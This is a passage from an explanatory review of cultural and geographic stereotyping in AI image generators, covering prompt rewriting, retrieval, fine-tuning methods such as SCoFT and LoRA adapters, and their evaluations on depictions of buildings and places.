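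Still, using "snow", "alpine" or "chalet" in nearly every prompt about a country, whatever the subject, is clearly a form of flattening. The spread may be high partly because mountains can appear in the background of almost any picture, while "sarmale", the Romanian cabbage rolls, mostly suits prompts about food. The Swiss group in the study by Kiden and colleagues also found its pictures stereotyped.

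### The added buildings and scenery

The table shows some of the words for buildings and scenery among each system's ten most distinctive additions:

| Place | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, palm, desert, mosque | pyramid, palm, mashrabiya, desert |
| Saudi Arabia | desert, dune, palm | desert, palm | desert, palm |
| Morocco (Arabic) | mosaic, tilework, desert | zellige, minaret, tilework | zellige, tilework, riad |
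| Mexico | cactus, colonial, terracotta | talavera, colonial, mural | colonial, talavera, agave |
| China | skyscraper, bamboo | skyscraper, neon | skyscraper, pagoda, eave |
| Switzerland (German) | alps, chalet, snow | alps, chalet, snow | alps, chalet, snow |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, picket | suburban, porch | suburban, brownstone, skyscraper |

A mashrabiya is a window with a carved wooden lattice, zellige is a mosaic of glazed tiles, a riad is a house around a courtyard, and talavera is a type of glazed pottery and tile.

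The three systems agree closely, though they come from only two companies. The American words describe places where many people live. The Egyptian words include ones for monuments, sand and a historic type of window, but none for an ordinary apartment block. Not all the non-Western words are old-fashioned, since "skyscraper" is on all three Chinese lists.

The word "colonial" is on all three Mexican lists. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, Mexicans found misplaced colonial architecture in Gemini's pictures. Prompt rewriting could explain this, but neither study tested that explanation.

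Urman and colleagues give no separate results for housing or public spaces, but their totals imply a minimum in the most extreme case. If the top ten words appeared in 96% of 280 prompts, they were absent from only about 11, so they must have appeared in at least 29 of the 40 prompts about housing and public spaces. For Egypt and Saudi Arabia, someone would have to calculate the housing and public space figures from the published prompts.

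### Do the added words change the picture?

An image model might draw pyramids in a picture of Egypt even if the prompt didn't mention them. To separate the effect of the image model from that of prompt rewriting, the researchers gave GPT-Image-1.5's original and rewritten prompts to two open models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL) and FLUX.2-dev, keeping all other settings the same. Another AI model wrote a description of each picture, and the researchers applied their measures to these descriptions.

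| | Markedness, SDXL | Markedness, FLUX.2 | Change in flattening, SDXL | Change in flattening, FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.691 → 0.707 | 0.583 → 0.660 | +22.5% | +9.2% |
| India | 0.775 → 0.780 | 0.692 → 0.743 | +3.6% | +2.0% |
| United Kingdom | 0.647 → 0.708 | 0.588 → 0.698 | +33.7% | +51.5% |
| United States | 0.601 → 0.647 | 0.529 → 0.627 | +6.6% | +1.2% |

The markedness scores are medians, and all the increases except India's in SDXL were statistically significant. The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. Some of these scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. An appendix describes this version as "prevalence + spread", so the researchers may have forgotten to divide by two, which wouldn't affect the percentage changes.

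Descriptions of FLUX.2's pictures for the British prompts included "union", as in Union Jack, 11.7% of the time with the original prompts and 40.1% with the rewritten ones. "Desert" rose from zero to 14.3% for Australia, and "suburban" from 1.8% to 12.9% for the United States.

The results for India are mixed. FLUX.2 drew bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts, so some stereotypes came from the image model itself. In SDXL, rewriting added words such as "marigold" and "rickshaw" to the descriptions but removed "unpaved", which had appeared in 6.7% of them. Urman and colleagues treat "unpaved" as a generic detail, but dirt roads are also a common cliché of poverty, so rewriting may have replaced one stereotype with others.

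The test shows that rewriting can cause stereotyped pictures, but it used only one rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano, and covered only four English-speaking places, of which India is the only non-Western one. It didn't include Egypt or Saudi Arabia, so it's unknown how many pyramids the image models would have drawn if the prompts hadn't mentioned them.

In a follow-up on Switzerland, the researchers compared pictures from English prompts ending in "in Switzerland", from rewritten versions of those prompts, and from prompts translated into German, French or Italian. Rewriting introduced words such as "fondue" and "watchtower", while translation mostly introduced unrelated ones such as "billboard". The median distance between the English and rewritten versions was 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in FLUX.2. These numbers are hard to interpret because almost any added detail, even a neutral one, changes the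 picture. A better control would be prompts rewritten to the same length without cultural details.

### When the picture is narrower than the prompt

A smaller experiment on Vienna shows that rewriting isn't always the narrowest step. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, gave several OpenAI systems the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times each. They recorded the first landmark named in each rewritten prompt and the main landmark in the foreground of each picture. One of their measures converts the landmarks' shares p into an equivalent number of equally common landmarks:

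D = 1 / Σ p²

Without a rewriter, GPT Image 1 drew St. Stephen's Cathedral in 29 of 30 pictures and the Karlskirche, another church, in the other. That gives a D of 1.07, which means the pictures had barely more variety than if they had all shown the same landmark.

In both systems that rewrote the prompt, DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o with GPT Image 1, the rewritten prompts included a wider range of landmarks than the pictures did. The image models were evidently strongly biased toward the cathedral. The comparison is imperfect because the first landmark in a text may not be the one in the foreground, and because it covers only Vienna, a Western city with an obvious symbol.

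Rewriting also caused a different kind of error. One rewritten prompt listed both the cathedral and the State Opera, and the picture showed these two real Vienna landmarks together in a view that doesn't exist.

### Why retraining can't remove an added pyramid

The image model receives only the rewritten prompt. If that prompt mentions pyramids in the background, a model that follows it will draw them, regardless of its training data. Retraining the model on thousands of photographs of ordinary streets in Cairo might improve the street, and perhaps the pyramids too, but it could remove the pyramids only by teaching the model to ignore part of the prompt. Users who did ask for pyramids would then not get them either, because the rewritten prompt doesn't show which words came from the user.

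A developer therefore has to correct the rewriter, for example by changing its instructions or using a different language model. This is probably much cheaper than retraining an image model, but Urman and colleagues didn't test it. It also wouldn't change what the image model adds by itself, such as the bindis in India and the cathedral in Vienna. The developer can find out which step needs correcting by comparing the original prompt, the rewritten one and the picture.

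### Looking up the details first

Rewriting can also add accurate information. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looks up a cultural term on Wikipedia, and searches the web if the article has too little. The language model LLaMA-3-70B adds this information to the prompt, then scores the result from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, historical background, purpose, visual details such as colour and shape, and comparison with a familiar object. If the total is 40 or less, the model writes feedback and tries again, up to five times.

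The researchers tested this with Stable Diffusion 2 on 25 terms from each of eight countries: China, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, the United States and Vietnam. Eight of the 25 were types of architecture or landmarks, such as the siheyuan, a Chinese courtyard house. For each term, people from the country or with at least three years' experience of it ranked four pictures from best (1) to worst (4). These are the average ranks from 66 participants:

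| Prompt | Represents the culture | Matches the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.73 | 2.53 |
| Looked-up text added without editing | 2.53 | 2.66 |
| Refined for clarity, background and purpose | 2.56 | 2.51 |
| Refined on all five criteria | 2.18 | 2.30 |

The fully refined prompt ranked first on both questions and beat the original in 61% of direct comparisons, a real but modest improvement, since 50% would mean no difference. Simply adding the looked-up text made the picture match the description less well, presumably because much of an encyclopedia article describes things a picture cannot show.

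The improvement was larger for terms that were rare in Stable Diffusion's training captions, which makes sense because the model needs less help with the Willis Tower in Chicago than with an unfamiliar Korean pot. This also makes Culture-TRIP more promising for little-known buildings than Rege and colleagues' earlier results suggested. Their longer prompts added only the building type and the country, whereas Culture-TRIP's prompts describe how the thing looks. But Jeong and colleagues don't report results for buildings separately, and some countries had only five or six raters. The fifth criterion is also risky for architecture, because comparing an unfamiliar temple with a famous church might make the model draw the church.

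In a simpler attempt, *CulturalFrames* (2025) took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each of ten countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash add the kinds of detail that human raters had found missing. An automatic score for how well the picture matched the prompt rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Some improvement was likely even without better prompts, because the test used only the worst cases. No human raters scored the new pictures.

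### Words or photographs

Some features of a building are hard to put into words, so a photograph may help more than a description. Thai, Khong and Le (2026), in *SAVIER*, compared the two on 50 Vietnamese subjects, six of them buildings or landmarks. For each subject, a person checked a list of visible features that the picture should contain. An AI model then judged what percentage of them, weighted by importance, was present:

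| | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Culture-TRIP | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Culture-TRIP with photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| SAVIER (photographs and a corrected prompt) | 69.6 | 67.3 |

Culture-TRIP raised FLUX.1-dev's score a lot and Stable Diffusion XL's very little. Adding one or two reference photographs raised both scores further. SAVIER, the researchers' own method, also examines the first picture and corrects the prompt before generating another, but these corrections made no clear difference to the score.

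With FLUX.1-dev, Culture-TRIP's prompts also made the pictures look more Chinese. An automatic rating of how well they fitted China rose from 2.54 to 3.08 out of 5, while the rating for Vietnam stayed at 2.50. A richer description can therefore add correct features and still make the whole picture look more like a better-known neighbouring country.

Photographs don't guarantee a correct building either. With SAVIER, Stable Diffusion XL drew all the listed features of a Cham tower, a type of brick temple tower, up from two-thirds. FLUX.1-dev drew only one-third of them, down from two-thirds. Stable Diffusion XL also got the roof of a Vietnamese communal house wrong after drawing it correctly before. The test used one picture per prompt and no human ratings, so these examples show only that such losses happen.

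In the *Unify-Agent* comparison described earlier, which covered 200 examples, reference photographs also helped much more than background text did. Using both gave slightly worse results than using the photographs alone, perhaps because the text made the model follow the request less closely.

### Systems that search the web before drawing

Several commercial systems can now search for information before generating an image. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image model can use Google Search to retrieve data for a prompt, according to *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gen-Searcher* that the model searches only for text, which often leads to inaccurate visual features. For example, it could retrieve the fact that a mosque has two minarets, but not an image showing their shape.

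Nano Banana 2 can also retrieve real images from the web and use them as visual context, according to *Developer Guide* (2026). The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models* gives particular buildings as an example of what the model can look up. The current version, Nano Banana 2.1, also supports search, according to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*.

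OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a "thinking mode" that uses live web search to turn a basic prompt into a researched one. This is prompt rewriting with access to current information. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reported that the extended outputs with thinking were available only to paying users at launch.

No known independent test measures whether search helps these systems draw ordinary houses and streets. The closest is KnowGen, a set of 630 prompts by Feng and colleagues that includes architecture and geography. Their search program, which finds both text and pictures, raised the score of the open model Qwen-Image by about 16 points out of 100 and that of Nano Banana Pro by about 3. These scores combine architecture and geography with subjects such as chemistry and sport. More seriously, Nano Banana Pro itself generated the reference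 pictures, so a building could match its reference and still be wrong.

Finding the right photograph is also difficult. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested search programs on 500 prompts about people's outfits, products and other things in the news in July 2026. The best existing set-up, which used GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference picture for 51.5% of the prompts. A model trained to check the sources and compare several pictures reached 67.2%. These aren't typical success rates, because the test included only subjects for which at least half of the image search results were wrong. But a small street could present the same problem if a search mostly returns pictures of the city's famous square.

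If researchers use GeoFidelity-Bench to test such systems, as Tan suggests, they should run each one with search on and off, and record the rewritten prompt and any photographs the search returns. Otherwise, if a picture shows the wrong street, they won't be able to tell whether the rewriter, the search or the image model caused the error.

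## Fine-tuning on small collections chosen by residents

If a picture is wrong even though the prompt and any reference photographs were right, the developer has to change the image model itself. Developers did this for Japanese Stable Diffusion and the Chinese system ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 with millions of captioned pictures, but many countries don't have that many on the web. In *SCoFT* (2024), Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues tried fine-tuning with fewer than 200 pictures per country, all chosen by people who had lived there.

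### The collection

The researchers' collection, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), covers China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria. For each country, at least five people who had lived there for at least five years supplied 20 to 30 pictures each. Some were their own photographs and others were links they had found through Google. They also wrote the captions, such as "the Eight Gates in the Fortress Wall of Seoul". The pictures fall into nine categories, including architecture and city, each with a traditional and a modern part.

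The main paper gives the size as 150 to 200 pictures per country, but the counts in its supplement are lower for three of the five:

| | Architecture | City | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | 27 | 189 |
| India | 21 | 16 | 148 |
| Korea | 20 | 21 | 162 |
| Mexico | 18 | 15 | 134 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 13 | 140 |

Only about a quarter of the pictures in CCUB are in the two categories that matter most for places. Its seventeen pictures of Nigerian architecture can't represent a range that runs from the moulded earth houses of the north to the office towers of Lagos. The imitation threshold of 200 to 600 images for a single face isn't directly comparable with these counts, because fine-tuning shows the model each picture many times, but it still suggests that CCUB won't teach a model many new kinds of building.

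The researchers had a more modest stated aim, which was to "prime" the model with a small, trustworthy collection. This suggests that much of any improvement would come from what the model had already learned. Shi and colleagues' experiments with unused cultural knowledge make this plausible.

Having residents choose the pictures doesn't remove every bias. A person who searches Google for "Nigerian house" chooses from what Google ranks highly, and the contributors were all university-educated. The supplement to *SCoFT* (2024) mentions a final check by additional reviewers, but the main text says the collection still needs more rigorous verification.

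### Four training signals

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately for each country, using LoRA with a rank of 64. Training ran for 3,000 steps with one picture per step, so each picture came up about 16 to 22 times. It took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. Their method, Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning (SCoFT), combines four training signals.

*Noise prediction* is the ordinary training described at the beginning, continued on the CCUB pictures and their captions. With so few pictures, this training alone tends to make the model produce near-copies of the collection's photographs when given their captions.

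*The memorisation penalty* works against this copying. A captioning program, BLIP, writes several plainer captions for each picture. In the researchers' example, the resident's caption describes a woman offering tea to another woman in a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, and the plain one describes two girls sitting at a table in China. The penalty is

L_M = ‖ε(x, c_resident, t) − mean ε(x, c_plain, t)‖

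where ε is the network's noise prediction for picture x at step t. Training pulls the prediction for the resident's caption towards the average prediction for the plain ones, so the detailed caption can't become a key to one particular photograph. For buildings this may have a cost. A captioning program might describe a hanok, a traditional Korean house, simply as a building, and the penalty would then weaken the very distinction that the resident's caption was meant to teach.

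*The perceptual comparison* uses finished pictures. The system adds noise to a CCUB photograph, the model removes it in 20 steps, and the system converts the result into pixels. It then compares this picture with the photograph using features from a layer of CLIP's image network. Unlike the pixel-by-pixel comparison that Shi and colleagues used, this method can rate two tiled roofs as similar even if no tile is in the same position.

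Tracing the error back through all 20 steps would need too much memory, so the researchers used only one. The first and noisiest step worked best, and they conclude that a model determines cultural features early in the drawing process and surface appearance later. However, *T-LoRA* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on very few pictures, traces overfitting to the same noisy steps, because training on them quickly teaches the model to repeat the positions and backgrounds in the training pictures. Both findings could be true, since the early steps may be where a model learns both what a Korean street looks like and how one photographer framed it.

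The new part of the method is the contrast, which uses the model's mistakes as bad examples. For each CCUB photograph, a program makes a depth map, an estimate of how far away every part of the scene is. Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning then draws five pictures that follow this map, using a plain caption with "in Korea" or another country added. These pictures have the same layout as the photograph but show the country as the model usually depicts it. A similarity measure, DreamSim, removes any that are close to the real photograph, since these aren't useful as bad examples.

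The formula for the contrast is

L_C = max(S(x̂, x⁺) − λ · S(x̂, x⁻) + m, 0)

Here x̂ is the picture from the model in training, x⁺ is the CCUB photograph, x⁻ is the biased picture, λ is the weight of the biased picture and m is a margin. Suppose λ is 1, m is 0.20, and x̂ is at a distance of 0.40 from x⁺ and 0.50 from x⁻. The loss is 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.10. The new picture is closer to the CCUB photograph than to the biased picture by only 0.10, so training continues to increase this difference until it reaches the margin. At distances of 0.35 and 0.55, the loss would be zero and this pair would no longer change the model's weights.

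The paper calls S a similarity, but the formula works only if S is a distance. Training reduces the loss, so if S were a similarity, training would make the pictures less like the residents' photographs and more like the biased ones. This is presumably a notation error, because the fine-tuned models' pictures did become more like the photographs. The contrast builds on the perceptual comparison, which is the term S(x̂, x⁺). The weights in the final sum are 0.7 for noise prediction, 0.3 for the memorisation penalty and 0.1 for the contrast. The contrast is slow to compute, so the system computes it only at every tenth step.

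Matching the layout makes sense for a photograph of people, where the pose isn't the cultural part, but a building's layout includes its roof outline and wall proportions, which often are cultural. A bad example that follows the depth map of a hanok may have roughly the right roof and differ mainly in its materials, colours and state of repair. The model probably learns more about these from the contrast than about the shape of buildings.

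### What residents preferred

To test the method, the researchers showed people four pictures at a time, all generated from the same prompt and the same random start. One came from Stable Diffusion and three from fine-tuned versions with more and more of the training signals. People with at least five years' experience of the country ranked the four from best (1) to worst (4) on four questions. These are the average ranks:

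| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Noise prediction and memorisation penalty | Perceptual comparison added | Contrast added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the description | 3.09 | 2.57 | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| Represents the culture | 3.07 | 2.56 | 2.35 | 1.84 |
| Least stereotypical | 2.98 | 2.66 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Least offensive | 3.07 | 2.59 | 2.30 | 1.78 |

The versions rank in the same order on every question, and the overall change is large for a scale from 1 to 4. The individual steps had less clear effects. In direct comparisons, people found the first fine-tuned version less offensive than Stable Diffusion 63% of the time. They also tended to find each later version less offensive than the one before it, 56% of the time after the perceptual comparison was added and 62% after the contrast was added.

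The survey was small. The paper reports 51 participants, but its counts by country (13 Korean, 11 Chinese, 10 Indian, 9 Nigerian and 7 Mexican) add up to 50. The average ranks in each row should add up to 10 but total between 9.7 and 9.9, so some people must have given ties or left gaps. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the result.

India was a partial exception. Under a statistical method that gives more weight to raters who agree with the others, the Indian group preferred the version without the contrast. Under a second method, its ranking matched everyone else's. Ten raters are too few to decide between the two results.

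A ranking also can't show how good the winning picture was. All four pictures could be poor, and the survey included no real photographs for comparison. The supplement reports a 75% to 80% reduction in perceived bias, but people said only which picture they found less stereotypical, not by how much. The figure may be the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won.

The survey didn't include a model trained on CCUB with noise prediction alone, so it can't separate the benefit of the residents' pictures from that of the memorisation penalty. A developer with 150 good photographs would want to know how much each contributes before adopting the more complicated method.

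### Closer to the collection

The researchers also computed the kernel inception distance (KID) between the generated pictures and two sets of photographs. One set consisted of CCUB pictures that they describe as held out from training. The other came from COCO, a general collection of everyday scenes. They multiplied the distances by 1,000, and lower is better:

| | CCUB, before | CCUB, after | COCO, before | COCO, after |
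|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25.2 | 14.7 | 4.40 | 5.10 |
| India | 40.0 | 18.3 | 4.40 | 5.46 |
| Korea | 28.1 | 17.4 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| Mexico | 25.8 | 24.4 | 4.40 | 4.33 |
| Nigeria | 32.7 | 23.3 | 4.40 | 4.99 |
| Average | 30.4 | 19.6 | 4.40 | 4.82 |

On average, the pictures became much more like the residents' photographs and slightly less like COCO's. Both changes were largest for India and negligible for Mexico.

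Within individual countries, these distances didn't match the raters' preferences. The Mexican raters put the full method first, although the version without the contrast was closer to the Mexican photographs (22.5). The Indian raters, by the first statistical method, preferred the version without the contrast, although the full method was closer to the Indian photographs. A developer who used KID to choose a version for each country would therefore have picked one that residents didn't prefer in both cases.

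It's also unclear where the test pictures came from. According to the supplement, there were 150 for each country, but CCUB has only 140 pictures of Nigeria and 134 of Mexico in total. Either the researchers collected a second set that they don't describe, or they trained on some of the test pictures, in which case a model could lower its distance partly by copying them.

The CLIP score fell from 0.813 to 0.799 as the rankings improved. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score isn't suitable for judging cultural competence. Their survey supports this conclusion, because people ranked the fine-tuned pictures higher even for matching the description.

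### Do the models copy their training pictures?

To measure copying, the researchers took ten captions per country from the training data, generated 20 pictures from each, and compared these with the original photographs. They did this for a model with noise prediction only and for one with the memorisation penalty as well:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to training photograph (CLIP) | 0.912 | 0.897 |
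| Similarity to training photograph (DINO) | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Similarity to training photograph (DreamSim) | 0.591 | 0.550 |
| Variety, training captions | 0.302 | 0.356 |
| Variety, new captions | 0.317 | 0.379 |

All the measures improved. The variety of pictures for new captions rose by about a fifth. This matters more for reducing flattening than the small drop in similarity, because a model that has memorized one Korean street will draw it whenever someone asks for a street in Korea.

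It is harder to tell how much copying remains, because the researchers don't give comparison figures for the 0.808 similarity, either for Stable Diffusion before fine-tuning or for two different photographs of the same subject. Some memorisation is what the user wants for a named landmark, since a correct picture of the Seoul fortress gates has to resemble a photograph of them. It becomes a fault only when the same gate appears in pictures of other places.

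The test also doesn't cover the full method. The perceptual comparison and the contrast both pull the model's pictures towards particular training photographs, so they might bring back some of the copying.

### A more modern country

The clearest evidence about buildings comes from a few examples. For "Photo of a traditional building, in Nigeria", Stable Diffusion drew a dirty, dilapidated structure. The fine-tuned model drew a town hall with a veranda, which residents recognised as traditional architecture of the Yoruba, one of Nigeria's largest peoples. This improvement is specific enough to check, but another Nigerian might object that the model now uses Yoruba architecture to represent all of Nigeria. The researchers acknowledge that groups within a large country may disagree about what good representation is.

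There are no separate scores for architecture or cities. The nine categories include food, clothing and festivals, so the survey results could have been the same if the models had learned to draw Korean dress correctly but their pictures of streets had hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues also write that their models "tend to modernize" the pictures, which they count as a reduction in stereotypes. Residents of Pakistan and Uganda who complained in other studies about dusty streets and thatched huts would agree, but a modern street isn't automatically more accurate. The Stable Diffusion pictures that the researchers highlight as wrong also all look run-down, lack greenery or both, and their method changed this too. Raters may simply prefer well-kept buildings with trees around them, as most people would in a picture of their own country. Including photographs of ordinary streets among the four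 choices would have helped to show whether raters were choosing the most accurate picture or the most flattering one.

The base model is also old. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, because many other fine-tuning studies had used it. In preliminary tests of some later versions, only Stable Diffusion XL was slightly better, which they attribute to similar training data. We can infer little from this about FLUX or today's commercial models, which might need less correction or might be harder to change with 150 pictures.

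Newer commercial models still draw unfamiliar architecture badly. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, gave 30 architectural prompts to five commercial generators, including Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3, and had two architectural historians check all 600 pictures. Pictures from common prompts were accurate 2.7 times as often as those from rare ones. The models also added too much ornament and confused medieval styles with their later revivals. The study tested styles, building types and technical terms rather than countries, but it suggests that small collections of well-captioned buildings would still help.

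### Filtering 143 million pictures instead

When the web has plenty of pictures from a culture, a developer can filter them automatically instead of asking residents to choose. Liu and colleagues, a different team from SCoFT's, did this for China in *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*. They started with 143 million pictures with Chinese captions from LAION, machine-translated the captions into English, and kept 300,000 picture-caption pairs. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model as in SCoFT, on about 1,600 times as many pictures of China as SCoFT used.

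Their filter looks for bad translations. It scores each pair with

A = A(original caption, translation) + A(picture, translation) + A(objects, translation)

The first part compares the Chinese and English captions word by word, using embeddings that work across languages. The second compares the picture with the English caption. In the third, a program detects the objects in the picture and checks whether the English caption mentions something similar. If the photograph shows a bridge that the translation omits, the score falls. The detector's vocabulary limits this check. If it labels a courtyard house only as "building", the check can't show whether the translator got the more specific word right.

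The team tested the result on C3, a set of 500 prompts that GPT-4 wrote to provoke mistakes about Chinese culture. Many describe several things at once, such as a garden with an arched bridge and lotus flowers. Human annotators scored the pictures on six criteria, of which these four are the most relevant to places (higher is better):

| | Objects present | Objects in the right position | Culturally appropriate | Coherent |
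|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.66 | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.17 |
| 300,000 pairs chosen at random | 4.27 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.96 |
| Chosen by caption comparison only | 4.68 | 4.47 | 4.61 | 4.16 |
| Chosen by CLIP | 4.66 | 4.54 | 4.56 | 4.12 |
| Chosen by the full filter | 4.74 | 4.65 | 4.71 | 4.33 |

Random selection produced more than half of the improvement on every criterion. Filtering added a good deal more, but the choice of filter made little difference. This is surprising because the filters' scores correlated weakly with people's judgements of 500 translated captions. The correlation was −0.09 for CLIP and only 0.21 for the full filter. A filter can evidently rank captions poorly and still remove enough bad ones to help.

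The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.07 to 0.17 in the ten-country landmark study. They had a week of trial annotation, and the team regularly cross-checked their work. That makes the scores more consistent, but not necessarily more representative of what Chinese people in general would say, since there were only five annotators, all fluent in English.

SCoFT and the C3 experiment used different prompts and questions, so they can't be ranked against each other. They also correct different things. The C3 filter checks whether a caption fits its picture, so a stereotyped picture passes if its caption is accurate. Nobody checked whether the 300,000 pictures showed China as its residents know it. But that many pictures can cover far more kinds of building than CCUB's 50 pictures of Chinese architecture and cities. The filter needs a large supply of captions in the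 local language, which exists for Chinese but not for Yoruba or Hausa.

A developer could combine the two approaches by collecting pictures widely, filtering them automatically and letting residents make the final choice. *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025) describes a tool for the filtering step, which has a vision-language model answer questions about each picture and keeps the pictures that best represent the topic. For places, this could favour the most typical views, which risks making a place look more uniform than it is.

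### Adapters for a single style

Many people now make a LoRA file for a single building tradition because the file is small and takes little computing power to train. Such a file is often called an adapter because users load it into an existing model when they need it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Sketch-Guided 3D Building Generation* (2026) includes an adapter for Japanese detached houses, trained on 100 pictures of facades. The researchers removed night scenes, strong reflections and blocked views. A program wrote the captions and people with architectural training checked them, which is more care than most projects take. But the pictures came mainly from the property listings of a housebuilder and a housing website, so the adapter learned Japanese houses as sellers present them. It may therefore be better suited to designing new houses than to drawing old neighbourhoods.

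*Typological Transcoding through LORA and Diffusion Models* (2025) covers the eclectic facades of Krakow, Poland. The researchers selected and labelled pictures by architectural typology, the classification of buildings by form and use, so that FLUX would learn how the parts of a facade fit together as well as how the surface looks. *Virtual Urbanism* (2026), a study of Tokyo, lists earlier adapters of this kind for regional styles and for heritage buildings in areas under renewal.

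Amateurs also make adapters and share them on Hugging Face, a website for models. *LHHouse LoRA*, by saramattar123, is for generating traditional Lebanese stone houses and was trained on 80 pictures with Arabic captions. Its base model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose text encoder was trained on English, so the adapter may have learned little from the captions beyond the invented trigger word "lhhouse". The page for *arabic-architecture-lora*, by AZAKEERO, still has "TODO" where the limitations and training data should be described, so users can't find out whether "Arabic" means Morocco, Yemen or a mixture.

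The most detailed measurements come from Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *K-StyleLoRA*, who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on 128 pictures of traditional Korean culture. Architecture was one of five subjects in their tests. They added two things to ordinary LoRA, a mechanism that strengthens the adapter where CLIP finds the content relevant to Korea, and a training signal that rewards closeness to a list of Korean concepts. They scored each picture by its CLIP similarity to the nearest Korean concept:

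| | All prompts | Prompts that mention Korea | Prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.291 | 0.299 | 0.250 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.255 |
| Ordinary LoRA with the Korean signal | 0.293 | 0.302 | 0.261 |
| K-StyleLoRA | 0.298 | 0.309 | 0.274 |

Ordinary LoRA made practically no difference by this measure. The training may have been too light, with a rank of 4 and about 320 weight updates, compared with a rank of 64 and 3,000 updates in SCoFT. Another possible explanation is that CLIP can't distinguish a fairly good picture of a Korean roof from a better one.

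The gain from the full method is hard to interpret because the test is circular. K-StyleLoRA uses CLIP's representation of Korean culture to steer training, and the score then measures closeness to that same representation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in CLIP may carry over. They had no human raters, so nobody from Korea confirmed that the generated buildings had improved.

The important test for all these adapters would use buildings kept out of training. An adapter that has learned a style should be able to draw a hanok that wasn't in its training set, with a plausible plan and roof, while one that has memorised 100 facades will produce variations on those. Researchers would set aside all photographs of certain buildings, describe those buildings in prompts, and have people who know the style compare the results with the photographs. There is no known published test of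 this kind for a non-Western building style. Setting aside single photographs isn't enough, because another picture of the same building may still be in the training set.

### Side effects on other places

Fine-tuning for one country can change how a model draws others. SCoFT reports no test of countries outside its collection. A model fine-tuned for Korea might put Korean roofs on Japanese temples, or one fine-tuned for Nigeria might put Yoruba verandas on houses in Ghana. The small increase in distance from COCO shows that general pictures changed, but COCO's pictures are too Western to reveal such errors.

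*K-StyleLoRA* gives an example of such a change. After fine-tuning, the model drew a Korean building for the prompt "traditional building", which didn't mention Korea. Lee and colleagues present this as a success, and it might be for a Korean company with Korean customers. For everyone else, it replaces one default they didn't ask for with another. The paper doesn't report what the model drew when a prompt named Japan or China.

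LoRA limits the damage, because removing the adapter restores the old model. *CultureCLIP* (2025), which fine-tuned a recognition model on cultural pictures, found that performance dropped by 22.5% and 26.0% in two comparisons when the researchers trained the model directly instead of using LoRA. The paper attributes the drops to forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge during new training. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), an Arabic system built for a whole region, also uses a light form of fine-tuning to limit overfitting. But removing an adapter solves the problem only for prompts that are clearly about other places. A service with 50 national adapters would have to decide which one to load for "a street market", or for a picture of a Korean restaurant in Mexico City.

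Research on language models offers a way to measure the side effects of fine-tuning. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with those of real people for 63 demographic groups, then used LoRA to fine-tune each model on the five groups it matched worst. It tested all 63 groups again, with 100 new answers per group, to see whether results for the other 58 had changed. A similar test for buildings would fine-tune a model on Korean architecture and generate houses and streets for several dozen countries, including Korea's neighbours, before and after fine-tuning, using the same random seeds. Residents could compare the old and new pictures without knowing which was which.

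## An Arabic image generator built for its region

The Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, has used LoRA fine-tuning with about half a million pictures to adapt an image generator to a whole region. The generator, Oryx-IG, is part of the second version of Fanar, the institute's set of Arabic AI systems, which Qatar's communications ministry sponsors. *Fanar 2.0* described this version in March 2026.

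The motive is partly political, as the team argues that a country relying on foreign AI may lose access to it or end up with systems that don't fit its values. The team describes Fanar as "sovereign" and independent of outside AI providers, but this is only partly true of the image generator. Its base model, FLUX.1-schnell, comes from the German company Black Forest Labs. The photographs came from Google Images and Flickr, and Google's Gemini graded the results. The team does control which pictures the model learns from and can run the finished model on its own machines.

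The team divides the cultural task into knowledge and preference. Its example of knowledge is the Museum of Islamic Art in Doha, which it expected to be rare in general training collections. Preference is what the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify a detail, such as whether a woman wears a hijab. A picture of Doha can show appropriate clothes but an inaccurate museum, so a test for places has to measure knowledge and preference separately.

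### Half a million pictures from 23,000 searches

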